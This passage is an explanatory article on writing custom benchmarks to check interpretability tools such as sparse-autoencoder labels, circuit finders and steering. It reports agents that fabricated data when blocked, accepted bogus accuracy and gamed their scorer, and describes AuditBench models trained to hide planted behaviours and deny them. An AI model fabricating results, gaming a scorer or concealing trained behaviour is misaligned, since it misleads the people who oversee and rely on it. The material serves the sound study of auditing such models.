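# Building a custom benchmark for interpretability tools during an analysis session

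## Interpretability tools, analysis sessions and why people build tests on the spot

An interpretability tool is a method for explaining what a neural network does, either by reading or altering its internals or by analysing its behaviour. A benchmark is a set of test questions (items) with an answer key and a scoring rule. Research groups publish benchmarks for interpretability tools, much as they do for models. People who inspect models also write their own small benchmarks mid-analysis, when a tool has just produced an answer they are not sure they can trust. A language model often writes and runs the test for them.

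### What the tools do

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. These numbers are the model's activations. A single position in the list, called a neuron, is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how researchers turned instead to features, which are usually directions in the whole space of activations that correspond to something a person can recognise.

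Researchers usually find features by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. It encodes an activation x as a long vector z whose entries are mostly zero, then reconstructs an approximation x̂ from z. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises using many entries at once. Each entry of z gives the strength of one feature, and a feature "fires" on a token when its entry is above zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and autoencoders with up to 34 million features, trained on the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Millions of features are too many to label by hand, so a language model reads passages on which a feature fires strongly and writes a short label. Because the label is a guess from a few examples, it can be wrong even when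 the feature itself is good.

Attribution means scoring how much each input or component mattered to an output. Aquin Labs (2026), a company that makes software for inspecting models, gives a small example in which a model with 1.2 billion parameters answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris". The software adds random noise to one prompt token at a time, runs the model again, and records how far the probability of "Paris" falls. "Capital", "of" and "France" account for nearly all of the effect, and "What" for almost none. Such scores should be interpreted with care because different attribution methods can give substantially different scores for the same prediction, and some methods, as Barez and colleagues note, are insensitive to the model's parameters.

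In activation patching, the analyst copies activations from one run of the model into another and sees how the output changes. Aquin's software first corrupts the prompt, then restores the clean activations one layer at a time. By the company's measure, layer 8 of the model's 16 layers accounts for 87% of the causal signal, so the model probably retrieves the fact there.

Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations as the model writes. When researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at a high value, the model mentioned the bridge in every response. Steering can show whether a feature influences what the model writes. A label is not enough to show this, because a feature can fire on all the text its label describes and still have no effect on the output.

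An agent is a language model that can call software, look at the result and decide what to do next. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compares an agent that plans its own patching experiments with a "one-shot" system, in which Claude Opus 4.1 receives a fixed batch of experimental results and interprets them in a single pass. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that labels features by writing sentences that should fire a feature and sentences that should not. One feature seemed to be about video, but sentences about music videos failed to fire it, and the agent concluded that it concerned recorded evidence.

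### What happens in a session

In an analysis session, a person or an agent inspects a loaded model in one continuous stretch of work. This usually takes place in a notebook, a document that holds code and results together and keeps the model in memory between steps. *You and Your Research Agent*, by the interpretability research company Goodfire, puts direct access to a live notebook first among the things an agent needs, because after a small mistake the agent can repeat one step instead of reloading the whole model. Seer, an open-source library for such sessions, sets up a rented machine with the model on it and lets an agent work there. Its developers say a typical experiment takes 10 to 60 minutes on a graphics processor that costs one or two dollars an hour. In Seer's tutorial *Hidden Preference*, the makers of the loaded model trained it to have a secret preference for thinking that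 the user is female. The agent knows the model only as "model_0" and has to find the preference with the interpretability libraries on the machine.

According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, even a short transcript produces thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them related to syntax or other things irrelevant to safety. That is far too many to read in a session, so the analyst skims the feature labels and uses them to choose which features to examine more closely.

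Suppose that an analyst is studying how a model handles health questions and finds a feature labelled "medical doubt". The feature fires where the model hedges about symptoms, but it also fires strongly on the words "add more salt if you think it needs it" in a recipe for lentil soup. The feature may track hedging of every kind, in which case the label is too narrow. It may have more to do with the word the model is about to write than with the text so far, or the label may be wrong. The analyst can investigate this one feature, but the session's conclusions already depend on a dozen others from the same tool, so the analyst wants to know whether the tool's labels are reliable at all.

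Plausible feature labels can mislead. A blogger, mvyleteljr (2026), read the text behind one plausibly labelled feature and found that it fired mostly on ungrammatical fragments and special characters, which Claude's analysis of the same data had missed. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked labels more systematically, using the first 50 features of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The labels came from Delphi, an open-source labelling library, and they rejected 19 of them. Seven labels were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the input when the feature was about the next word. Two were false (a feature for tokens ending in "u" was labelled "short substrings"), and three were too wordy or unclear to use.

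The failure rate was 19 of 50 features, or 38%, but with so few features the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 52%. The rate was measured on one layer of one model, with labels written by one language model, so an analyst studying another model has to measure it again.

### Fixed suites and tests written in the session

The alternative is to use a published suite. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests agents that do research with sparse autoencoders. It scores the features an agent finds on three measures, which are roughly how strongly a feature responds to the concept (activation rank), how little it responds to anything else (activation selectivity) and how well it changes the output (steering). It compares these features with ones that experts chose from Neuronpedia, a public site with a searchable collection of 50 million features and other directions. Ten agents took the test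 in several independent runs each. Opus came first on rank, Kimi on selectivity and Grok 4.6 on steering, and their scores can be compared because all the agents faced the same evaluation. The suite would help a team choose an agent for a long project, but the analyst with the soup recipe couldn't use it to check whether the labels on a particular model hold up outside medical text.

A test written in the session lacks that comparability but fits the question. Aquin Labs sells a product for building such tests, the Benchmark Builder. The company argues, on its Substack page (aquinf03) and elsewhere, that analysts will almost never bother with a test if they have to stop, choose a suite, configure it and collect the results somewhere else. With the Builder, the analyst types a request in plain language into the chat beside the model. An agent writes the prompts, runs them on the model or checkpoint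 loaded in the session, and chooses a scoring method. A card then appears in the chat with the number of prompts and a score from 0 to 100 for each ability tested.

The company warns that a score depends on the prompts the agent happened to write, so it is not comparable with published results unless the user asks for a named standard benchmark. Scores from different scoring methods are not comparable either. For example, 67% on mathematics with partial credit is not the same as 67% on factual recall. aquinf03 recommends making the same request for two models within a session and comparing how they rank. This is sound only if both models get the same prompts, since otherwise a difference in scores could come from the questions rather than the models.

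All of this is a vendor's description of its own product, and outsiders would find it hard to check. The page for Aquin Labs' software package, *Aquin SDK*, has a proprietary licence that forbids reverse engineering, and its instructions for developers include a check that no source code has leaked into the release.

Some benchmark builders are more open. *Creating Custom Benchmark Suites* is the manual for a builder released under the Apache 2.0 licence. The user names a topic, a model on the user's own computer writes multiple-choice questions with answers, and the user deletes the bad questions. The manual warns that the generated answers can be wrong and recommends a first batch of only five to ten questions. Kiln, an application that also runs locally, produces a test set and a judge (a language model that grades free-text answers) in about ten minutes, by its developers' estimate. In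 *AI's new benchmark rule*, McConnon describes YourBench, an open-source tool from the AI platform Hugging Face that builds benchmarks from a company's own data.

### Testing the model or testing the tool

None of these three can directly substitute for what the analyst needs, because they all test models. The Benchmark Builder mostly does too, and its maker's examples are mathematics, factual recall and reasoning. An analyst who asks such a builder for "a benchmark on medical doubt" could easily get twenty questions about how well the model hedges, which would not test the labels.

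The two kinds of test can score the same answer in opposite ways. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. A test of the model has "Canberra" in its answer key, so the model loses the mark. In a test of an interpretability tool, the correct answer is whatever the model does, so the key has "Sydney", and a tool whose output led a reader to predict "Sydney" gets the mark. For the soup recipe, an item might be a sentence with the label "medical doubt", and the question would be whether the feature fires on that sentence. The analyst finds the answer by running the sentence through the model.

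Aquin's software does contain tests of this second kind, separate from the Builder. For its InterpScore, the software takes ten sentences on which the feature should fire according to its label and ten on which it should not, and records the feature's highest activation in each. It then computes Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. aquinf03 treats a score near 1 as a sign of a reliable label, but a label can score 1 and still be a mediocre guide to the feature. If the activations follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 1 means that a random sentence from the "should fire" group has a higher activation than a random one from the other group only about 76% of the time. With ten sentences in each group, the standard error of d is also close to 0.5.

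Two other scores don't depend on the label. One measures the similarity of the sentences on which the feature fires, as a sign that it represents a single concept. The other measures how much the model's predictions shift when the software deletes the feature's contribution. When both are high and InterpScore is low, the company advises keeping the feature and writing a new label. That might be the right fix for "medical doubt". But a feature for hedging in general would fire on sentences about unrelated topics, such as rashes and soup, so a similarity measure that responds mainly to topic would give it a low score, however coherent it was.

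Tests of labels have open-source counterparts. Delphi includes two. In "detection", a language model reads a feature's label and predicts which sentences activate the feature, and in "fuzzing" it does the same for single tokens. Dataiku's *Introducing Kiji Inspector* presents an open-source toolkit with an adapted version of fuzzing, meant to catch labels that sound plausible but are wrong. Goodfire has released its notebook software with a set of interpretability tasks, but does not call them a formal benchmark because nobody has audited them rigorously. An analyst could build a fair equivalent of Aquin's feature scores from these parts and would be able to read the code.

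### One pair of hands

With any software, a test written during a session has a problem that published suites largely avoid. The same person or agent sees the surprising result, decides what counts as a right answer, writes the items, adjusts the tool and reads the score. In the recipe example, the analyst would naturally include some cooking sentences, notice that the labels fail on them, and change the instructions to the labelling model until they pass. The score goes up, but the labels may not have improved for anything except cooking, and the analyst may have fitted the tool to the test (overfitting) without meaning to cheat.

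Using an agent does not remove the problem. Goodfire found that its agents were biased towards optimism. Some made up data when a bug blocked the real results, and some accepted an accuracy of 100% that came from an error in their own code. One described an F1 score of 0.5 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect) as "meaningful signal". These are one company's observations, and Goodfire gave no count of how often each problem occurred.

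Parkhamchuk and Payne built a labelling agent that could see its own score as it worked. In one run it tested four theories about a feature, then made 45 attempts to reword its explanation, without investigating further, for a gain of 2%. The researchers had also given it a steering tool for features that act on the next word, but it seldom used the tool because steering results did not raise its score. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one did better than both the agent and Delphi. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that every approach they tried drifted towards gaming the scorer.

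## Turning a question into a claim that can be scored

"Is this tool any good?" is hard to test because almost any result fits some answer to it. To make a claim that can fail, the analyst specifies the tool's output, the inputs for which the claim should hold, a score, and a threshold below which they will abandon the claim. For the labels on the health model, the analyst might write: "For the 50 features I plan to cite, the labels distinguish passages where the feature fires from passages where it does not, with a mean AUROC of at least 0.85 on medical and everyday text." Testing the labels on recipes could refute this claim. Barez and colleagues note recent calls in the field for reproducible, falsifiable claims like this.

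Most claims about interpretability tools are of five kinds: (1) a label predicts where a feature fires, (2) a tool finds the components that matter for a behaviour, (3) intervening on what the tool found changes the output in the stated way, (4) the tool's output helps a reader predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, or (5) the tool's output helps an investigator uncover a fact that the model conceals. Each kind needs its own score, and success on one is weak evidence for the others.

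### Where a feature fires

The usual score for a label is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher value than a random negative one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(a⁺ > a⁻) + ½ P(a⁺ = a⁻)

Suppose the feature labelled "medical doubt" has activations of 5, 3 and 0 on three sentences that fit the label, and 2, 0 and 0 on three that don't. Pairing each fitting sentence with each non-fitting one gives nine pairs. The fitting sentence's activation is higher in six, equal in two and lower in one. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A worthless label would get about 0.5 and a perfect one would get 1.

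An analyst can write sentences to match the label and measure the activations, as in this example, or start from real text and give a language model the label, but not the activations, and ask it to predict where the feature fires. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the second method. A Qwen model and a Mistral model each write labels and then test the other's. The test passages come from different articles than the ones used to write the labels. The test for each feature uses up to 50 passages where the feature fires, drawn from across its range of activation strengths, and 50 random passages where it does not fire.

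Random negatives make an easy test. If they are football reports and computer code, the label "health" would score about as well as "medical doubt". The same study therefore adds harder negatives, passages where the feature does not fire but another feature with a similar direction does. For "medical doubt", these might include confident medical advice, where the label "health" would fail.

Plain accuracy is also misleading when a feature rarely fires. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that SAEBench, a suite for sparse autoencoders, scores labels by the share of passages for which a judge correctly predicts whether the feature fires. If a feature fires on 2 passages in 100, a judge that always answers "no" is 98% accurate. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) avoids this problem by using balanced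 sets of up to 64 positive and 64 negative passages. Even so, one label in that paper, which covered "speech attribution, prepositional phrases, and formal contextual markers", scored 0.84 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing. Prepositional phrases appear in most English sentences, so that label seems too broad to support a finding.

A gap between those two scores can be a sign that a label describes the right tokens but ignores their context. As *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) explains, such a label can do well on fuzzing, where the judge sees marked tokens, and worse on detection, where it sees only the passage. High scores on both support the claim that the label accurately predicts when the feature fires on text like the test text. They don't show how well the label does on other text or whether the feature affects what the model writes.

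### Components that matter

Other tools are meant to locate the parts of a model that produce a behaviour. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares such tools in two tracks. The first covers circuits, sets of components and the connections between them. The second covers variables, such as the digit a model carries when it adds.

Both tracks use the same four tasks. In indirect object identification, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The others are addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object (the prompt contains the answer), and ARC, a set of school science questions. The second track also uses questions about cities from RAVEL, an older benchmark. Four of the five models are public: GPT-2 Small,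 Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The researchers trained the fifth to contain a known circuit for indirect object identification.

To score a circuit C, MIB keeps C as it is and gives every other component the value it would have on a counterfactual input, for instance the same sentence with a third name in place of the second "John". Let m be the difference between the logits of the two competing answers (a logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities). Faithfulness is then

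f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the whole model and ∅ the model with every component replaced. If m is 4.0 for the whole model, 0.4 with everything replaced and 3.1 for the circuit, f is 2.7/3.6, or 0.75.

A tool could get a perfect f by returning the entire model. MIB therefore measures f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and computes two areas over the size k:

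CPR = ∫ f dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk

A higher circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, while the best circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0. A circuit can score well on CPR but worse on CMD if it omits components that work against the right answer. For example, if faithfulness f is about 1.3 at every circuit size, CPR is 1.3, which is better than the whole model's 1, but CMD is 0.3 because the circuit no longer behaves like the model. CPR therefore fits the claim "these components help the model do the task", and CMD fits the claim "this circuit does what the model does".

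A form of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients had the best average on both measures. It uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if a single connection took its counterfactual value, so it needs only a few runs of the model instead of one per connection. Its CMD ranged from 0.00 to 0.22 on the public models, against 0.68 to 0.75 for random circuits, which shows that the benchmark can at least be used to distinguish a working tool from a random one.

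A low CMD is limited evidence that a tool finds the true circuit. Exact activation patching, which measures the effect of every connection directly, had the lowest CMD of any method on GPT-2's version of the Mary-and-John task (0.02). But on a different model, whose circuit is known, it ranked the true connections with an AUROC of 0.28, worse than the random baseline's 0.44. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run this slow method on too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time can miss their joint effects.

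The choice of counterfactual also changes the claim. If the replacement name is random, the circuit only has to account for the model's preference for "Mary" over a random name, which is a different task from producing "Mary" unprompted. A high faithfulness score also doesn't show what the components compute or whether other components in the model could do the same job.

Later results also depend on the measure. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on MIB. For GPT-2 on the Mary-and-John task, a mixture of four existing methods had a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the gradient method above, but both had a CMD of 0.03. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner across the two measures.

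MIB's treatment of test data is worth copying. Each task has a training set for finding circuits or variables, a validation set for tuning, a public test set for quick checks and a private test set for the final score. Users never see the private set. They upload their circuits, and the leaderboard runs the evaluation. For the Mary-and-John task, the four sets share no sentence templates, names, places or objects, so a tool can't succeed by finding components that respond to particular names. Mueller and colleagues also pair each input with a fixed counterfactual, so that every tool is tested on the same comparison. The sets vary in size, though, and the private set has 1,000 Mary-and-John sentences but only 50 questions about colours.

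### Interventions that change behaviour as stated

MIB's second track tests a stronger claim, that a tool has found where the model stores a particular quantity. The researchers first write down a simple algorithm that the model might follow. For addition, the algorithm includes a variable for the carry. Given 17 + 25, it carries 1 and returns 42. Given 30 + 47, it carries 0. If it computes the first sum using the carry from the second, it returns 32.

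The test does the same thing inside the model. It runs the model on 17 + 25 with the features that supposedly hold the carry set to the values they have on 30 + 47. If the model now answers "32", the item counts as a success. The share of successes is the interchange intervention accuracy. The output has to change to the answer the claim predicts, which is a stricter requirement than changing at all.

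The table gives results for Llama-3.1 8B, as percentages averaged over layers and sets of counterfactuals. Distributed alignment search learns directions in the activations, guided by the algorithm. The methods in the next two rows use a learned mask to select the model's neurons or the features of a sparse autoencoder. The method in the last row swaps the whole activation vector.

| Tool | Country of a city | Position of the right choice | Carried one |
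|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 58 | 77 | 54 |
| Neurons | 53 | 66 | 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 50 | 58 | 38 |
| Whole vector | 47 | 46 | 35 |

Distributed alignment search performed best in most settings, as expected, because it is the only method that learns its features from the hypothesis under test. More surprisingly, sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons, which they are meant to improve on. These results cover only variables that the researchers had specified in advance, so the features may still be useful for exploring a model when nobody knows yet what to look for.

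A low score here could mean that the tool is bad or that the model doesn't contain the variable being tested, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two. On Gemma-2, every tool scored at chance for the carried-one variable, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the model may contain no such variable. They also dropped every item the model answered wrongly, so the scores don't cover the model's mistakes.

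High scores can also mislead. In the competition, two more flexible versions of distributed alignment search raised the score for a city's country from 58 to 70. But Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method may be able to find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't use. Part of the gain could come from the tool itself learning the variable.

An analyst who skips the intervention can't safely infer its effect from how a feature's activations vary with the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show why in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* If two activations in a model are equal on every ordinary input, but the output depends only on the second, then the first predicts the output perfectly even though changing it alone has no effect. No amount of ordinary data would reveal this, because the two activations never differ in it.

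They propose estimating the effect of a planned edit Δ from gradients:

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H)ᵀ ∇F(H)]

H is the model's activations, F is the output of interest (such as the log-probability of an answer), and ∇F(H) is the rate at which F changes as the activations change. The average is over prompts and takes only one backward pass per prompt.

In one case, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Deleting the feature that a discovery method ranked first barely changed that probability, but deleting the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after their main analysis, using a rule that favoured such a contrast, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

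The broader results cover four pairs of models and autoencoders. When deleting a feature had any effect, the gradient estimate got the effect's direction right in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe, which predicts the output from the feature's activation, got it right in 17–35%. Part of this gap comes from the scoring. The probe used only the last token, so it predicted no effect for features that never fire there, which counted as wrong. For steering at five times a feature's maximum observed activation, the gradient estimate was off by more than half the size of the real effect for most features, so an analyst who plans to steer that hard has to test the steering itself.

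An intervention that works as stated supports a claim about that edit, at that strength, on prompts like those in the test. It doesn't prove that the feature is the only cause of the behaviour.

### Predicting the model and finding what it conceals

Simulatability is how well a reader with an explanation can predict what the model will do on inputs they haven't seen. The score is the uplift, which is the reader's accuracy with the tool's output minus their accuracy without it. Suppose a reader has to predict, for 40 new health questions, whether the model will tell the user to see a doctor. If the reader is right on 26 without the tool's feature labels and on 32 with them, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

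The inputs have to be new, because a reader who has already seen the model's answers can repeat them. They also have to be hard enough that an explanation can improve the reader's score. If the model sends 38 of the 40 users to a doctor, the reader can score 95% by always guessing "doctor", and even an accurate explanation will look useless. An analyst can avoid this by choosing questions on which the model's behaviour varies, or pairs of questions that differ in one detail, such as how long a symptom has lasted.

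A large uplift supports the claim that the tool's output contains useful information about the model's behaviour on that kind of question. It doesn't show whether the output is true of the model's internals. The sentence "this model sends people to a doctor whenever they mention their heart" could produce the same uplift, and someone could have written it just from reading the model's replies. A large uplift is therefore enough for an analyst who only needs to forecast behaviour, but not for one who wants to know which feature to alter. Mueller and colleagues mention a simulatability benchmark, ALMANACS, but place it outside both of their tracks because predicting a model doesn't require locating anything inside it.

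The last kind of claim is that a tool helps an investigator uncover a hidden fact. An analyst could test this with Seer's tutorial, in which an agent looks for a model's secret preference about the user's gender. The analyst would run the investigation many times with and without the tool, and compare how often the agent names the preference. If the agent succeeds in 14 of 20 runs with the tool and 9 of 20 without it, the uplift is 25 percentage points.

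Testing whether an agent can use the tool to find a model's secret comes closest to what auditors want from interpretability, but the score combines the tool's quality with the investigator's skill. The agent may have found the secret by asking the model ordinary questions and hardly used the tool. Secrets with few possible values are also easy to guess. An agent that suspects a preference about gender will guess the right one about half the time, but it would almost never guess a secret codeword. Repeating the investigation on one model, however often, gives little evidence of how well the tool would work on a different secret.

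### Three scores for one feature

Aquin's three feature scores rate a feature's label, coherence and effect on the model's predictions. aquinf03 advises reading them side by side instead of combining them, which is sound because each measures something different and has its own faults.

InterpScore tests a label by computing Cohen's d between activations on sentences that fit the label and activations on sentences that don't, capped at 1. If both groups of activations are normally distributed with equal variance, AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.76, a d of 2 gives 0.92 and a d of 3 gives 0.98. Labels with these d values would all receive an InterpScore of 1, so the score can't distinguish a mediocre label from an excellent one.

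Feature activations are mostly zero, so they are far from normally distributed, which can make the problem worse. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 on four of the ten sentences that fit its label, and zero on the other six and on all ten controls. The means differ by 1.6 and the pooled standard deviation is 1.46, so d is 1.10. The label gets a full score even though the feature did not fire on most of the sentences that fit it and the AUROC is only 0.70.

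Twenty sentences also make for a noisy estimate. The standard error of d is approximately

√((n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂) + d²/(2(n₁ + n₂)))

With ten sentences in each group and a d of 1, the standard error is √(0.2 + 0.025), or 0.47. The 95% interval for d is then about 0.07 to 1.93, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.91 under the same normal assumption. A label with a true d of 0.5, hardly better than useless, would get the maximum score in roughly one test out of seven. Using fifty sentences in each group would cut the standard error to 0.21. The analyst can also compute AUROC from the activations already measured, which removes the clipping but not the noise.

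To compute the second score, purity, the software turns each sentence on which the feature fired into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs. If three sentences about rashes have similarities of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7, the purity is 0.75. Adding the sentence about salting soup, which also hedges but has a similarity of only 0.1 to each of the others, lowers the purity to 0.43. Purity can also come out too high if the analyst reuses the sentences written for the label test. Those sentences share a topic by design, so the feature could look pure while also firing on many kinds of text that nobody tried.

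The third score, causal use, is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions for the next token with the feature (P) and without it (Q):

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and some other word 0.2, and removing the feature changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. It would also be about 0.09 if removing the feature raised "Paris" to 0.93. KL divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction, so it can't show that the "medical doubt" feature makes the model more doubtful.

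The software averages the divergence over all the places where the feature fires and divides by the entropy of the original predictions, a measure of how uncertain they were. aquinf03 describes the result as a number from 0 to 1, but the division doesn't guarantee this. If the model gives one word a probability of 0.99 and removing the feature lowers it to 0.5, with the rest on one other word, the divergence is about 11 times the entropy. Unless the software caps the score at some point, a few places where the model was very confident can dominate it.

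The three scores can disagree even without these flaws. aquinf03 reports that removing some coherent, clearly labelled features had almost no effect. The post calls these features "decorative", which may be an overstatement, because another part of the model could carry the same information and compensate for the removal. The reverse also happens when a language model mislabels a feature that has a strong effect.

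### Choosing the score

The best rule is to test a finding the way it will be used. If the analyst will report that certain features fired on a transcript, the test should measure firing on similar transcripts. If the analyst plans to delete or steer a feature, the test should make that edit at the intended strength and measure the behaviour it is supposed to change. If the analyst will forecast how the model treats users, the test should score predictions on the kinds of questions users ask.

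Direct tests can be slow, so scores that are quick to compute are useful for choosing which features to test. Guo and colleagues recommend using activation-based scores to find candidate features, and supporting claims about an intervention with evidence about that intervention. An analyst could use AUROC to reduce a thousand features to ten and then delete each of the ten in turn.

In the health example, suppose the analyst wants to report that the "medical doubt" feature makes the model hedge about symptoms. An AUROC of 0.95 for the label wouldn't support that claim. The analyst should remove the feature, ask the model new questions about symptoms, and count how many hedges disappear.

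## Finding an answer key that can be trusted

To judge whether a tool is right, an analyst needs the correct answer from a source other than the tool. Ordinary language models don't come with one, because nobody wrote down how they work. Researchers therefore build a network whose mechanism they already know, use a circuit that other people have worked out by hand, deliberately train a behaviour into a model, or change a model's input and measure what happens.

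| Source of the key | How exact it is | Model it applies to | Available in a session? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known circuit | Exact, down to the component | A small network that does one task | Yes, if compiled or downloaded. Training one takes hours |
| Published human analysis | Uncertain and possibly incomplete | An ordinary model that someone has already studied | Yes, if one exists |
| Planted behaviour | Exact about what the makers taught the model | A fine-tuned copy of an ordinary model | Usually only as a download |
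| Measured behaviour | Exact up to sampling and grading error | The model in the session | Yes |

### Circuits known by construction

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote the mechanism first and then derived the network from it. Their compiler, Tracr, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The programs are written in RASP, a language with two kinds of instruction that roughly match the two kinds of layer in a transformer. Elementwise instructions transform each position separately, as MLP layers do, and select-aggregate instructions gather information from other positions, as attention layers do.

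One example program computes, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "x a c x", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program marks every "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, then averages the marks up to each position. Tracr lists the program's steps and the values each step can produce. It then turns each step into a block of weights, assigns the blocks to layers, and reserves separate dimensions of the activations for each variable. Twelve of the finished network's 14 dimensions hold the input, and the other two hold the marks and the averages. Of its four layers, the second marks the "x" tokens, the third takes the average, and the first and last do nothing, so a tool that attributes any of the computation to the first layer is wrong.

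Compiled networks are very unlike trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero and that each variable has its own dimensions, whereas ordinary models probably pack many features into fewer dimensions. A tool could do well on a compiled network just by looking for nonzero values, which wouldn't work on a language model. Lindner and colleagues had compressed some of their networks to make them more realistic, but components that were entirely zero stayed zero.

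InterpBench instead trains networks by gradient descent to follow a known program. As in MIB's second track, one variable takes its value from a source input s during a run on a base input b. Training applies the same swap to the program and to the network, and penalises any difference between their outputs:

Σ Loss(I(H, b, s, V), I(L, b, s, Π(V)))

H is the program, L is the network, V is a variable in the program, Π(V) is the set of network components assigned to V, and I is the output after the swap. Suppose b is "x a c x" and s is "a a a a". If the program's marks come from s, they are all 0, so its output at the last position is 0 instead of 1/2. The network therefore also has to output 0 when the activations of its marking component come from s.

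This loss never touches components without an assigned role, so they could learn part of the computation unnoticed. The answer key would then be wrong, and a tool that correctly found those components would lose marks for it. Gupta and colleagues added a second loss, which swaps the activations of an unassigned component U and penalises any departure from the correct answer y:

Σ Loss(y, I(L, b, s, U))

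They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the required output on every validation input. Training usually took 1 to 8 hours per network on one graphics card. The collection later grew to 86 networks, 85 based on RASP programs and one on a simplified circuit for the Mary-and-John task.

To check how realistic their networks were, Gupta and colleagues removed the components that a circuit-finding method had rejected and measured how much accuracy fell. On 11 randomly chosen tasks, the InterpBench networks resembled normally trained networks more closely than the Tracr networks did. Earlier work had left it unclear which of two circuit-finding methods was better. Scoring both against InterpBench's answer key showed that one outperformed the other, with a p-value of about 0.0004.

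Each network does only one task, though, so it has too few features to test a sparse autoencoder. Also, the unassigned components are inert only on inputs like the training inputs.

Researchers still use both kinds of network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) starts from compiled RASP programs and describes a dataset of 121 such programs written by GPT-4. In a session, an analyst could compile one of these programs to check a circuit-finding tool before using it on a larger model. If the tool can't find a two-step circuit, the analyst probably has a bug to fix. The analyst would still know little about how well a tool that passes this check will work on a model that answers health questions.

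### Circuits worked out by hand

For an ordinary model, the nearest substitute is a published analysis of it. The best-known example is the analysis of how GPT-2 Small does the Mary-and-John task. In Gupta and colleagues' simplified version of that circuit, one attention head (a unit within an attention layer) detects the repeated name, a second passes this information on, and a third raises the logits of all names except the repeated one. An analyst can copy such a list from a paper in minutes and compare it with a tool's output. The features that experts chose for SAEScientist-Bench are the same kind of key.

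Gupta and colleagues call circuits curated by people "expensive and possibly unreliable". Reusing a published circuit as an answer key saves the work of finding it, but any errors or omissions carry over. Suppose a circuit has 26 components and the published analysis lists only 20 of them. Against this key, a perfect tool that returns all 26 has a precision of 77% (20/26), while a worse tool that misses the same six components scores 100%.

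This kind of key is therefore more useful for finding omissions than for counting false alarms. If the tool misses a component that the paper confirmed by intervention, the tool has probably made a mistake. If the tool returns a component that the paper doesn't mention, the analyst has to test that component before counting it as an error. For most models and most behaviours, including hedging about symptoms, nobody has published a circuit.

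### Behaviours planted by training

Researchers can also train a behaviour into an ordinary model, and they often call the result a model organism. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) altered the training data of image classifiers so that certain triggers, such as a small patch, an artistic style or an object in the scene, would change the network's answer. They then tested whether interpretability tools helped people identify the triggers. Some tools helped much more than others, and style triggers were very hard to find.

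In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours are easy to notice, such as flattering every user. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model trains on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it trains on 40,000 invented documents that describe the assistant as having the behaviour. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, which would make the test too easy, so the researchers trained them not to, either using only examples of good concealment or using a method called KTO,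 which also penalises examples of confession. Combining the two planting methods with the two concealment methods gives four models for each of 14 behaviours, or 56 in total.

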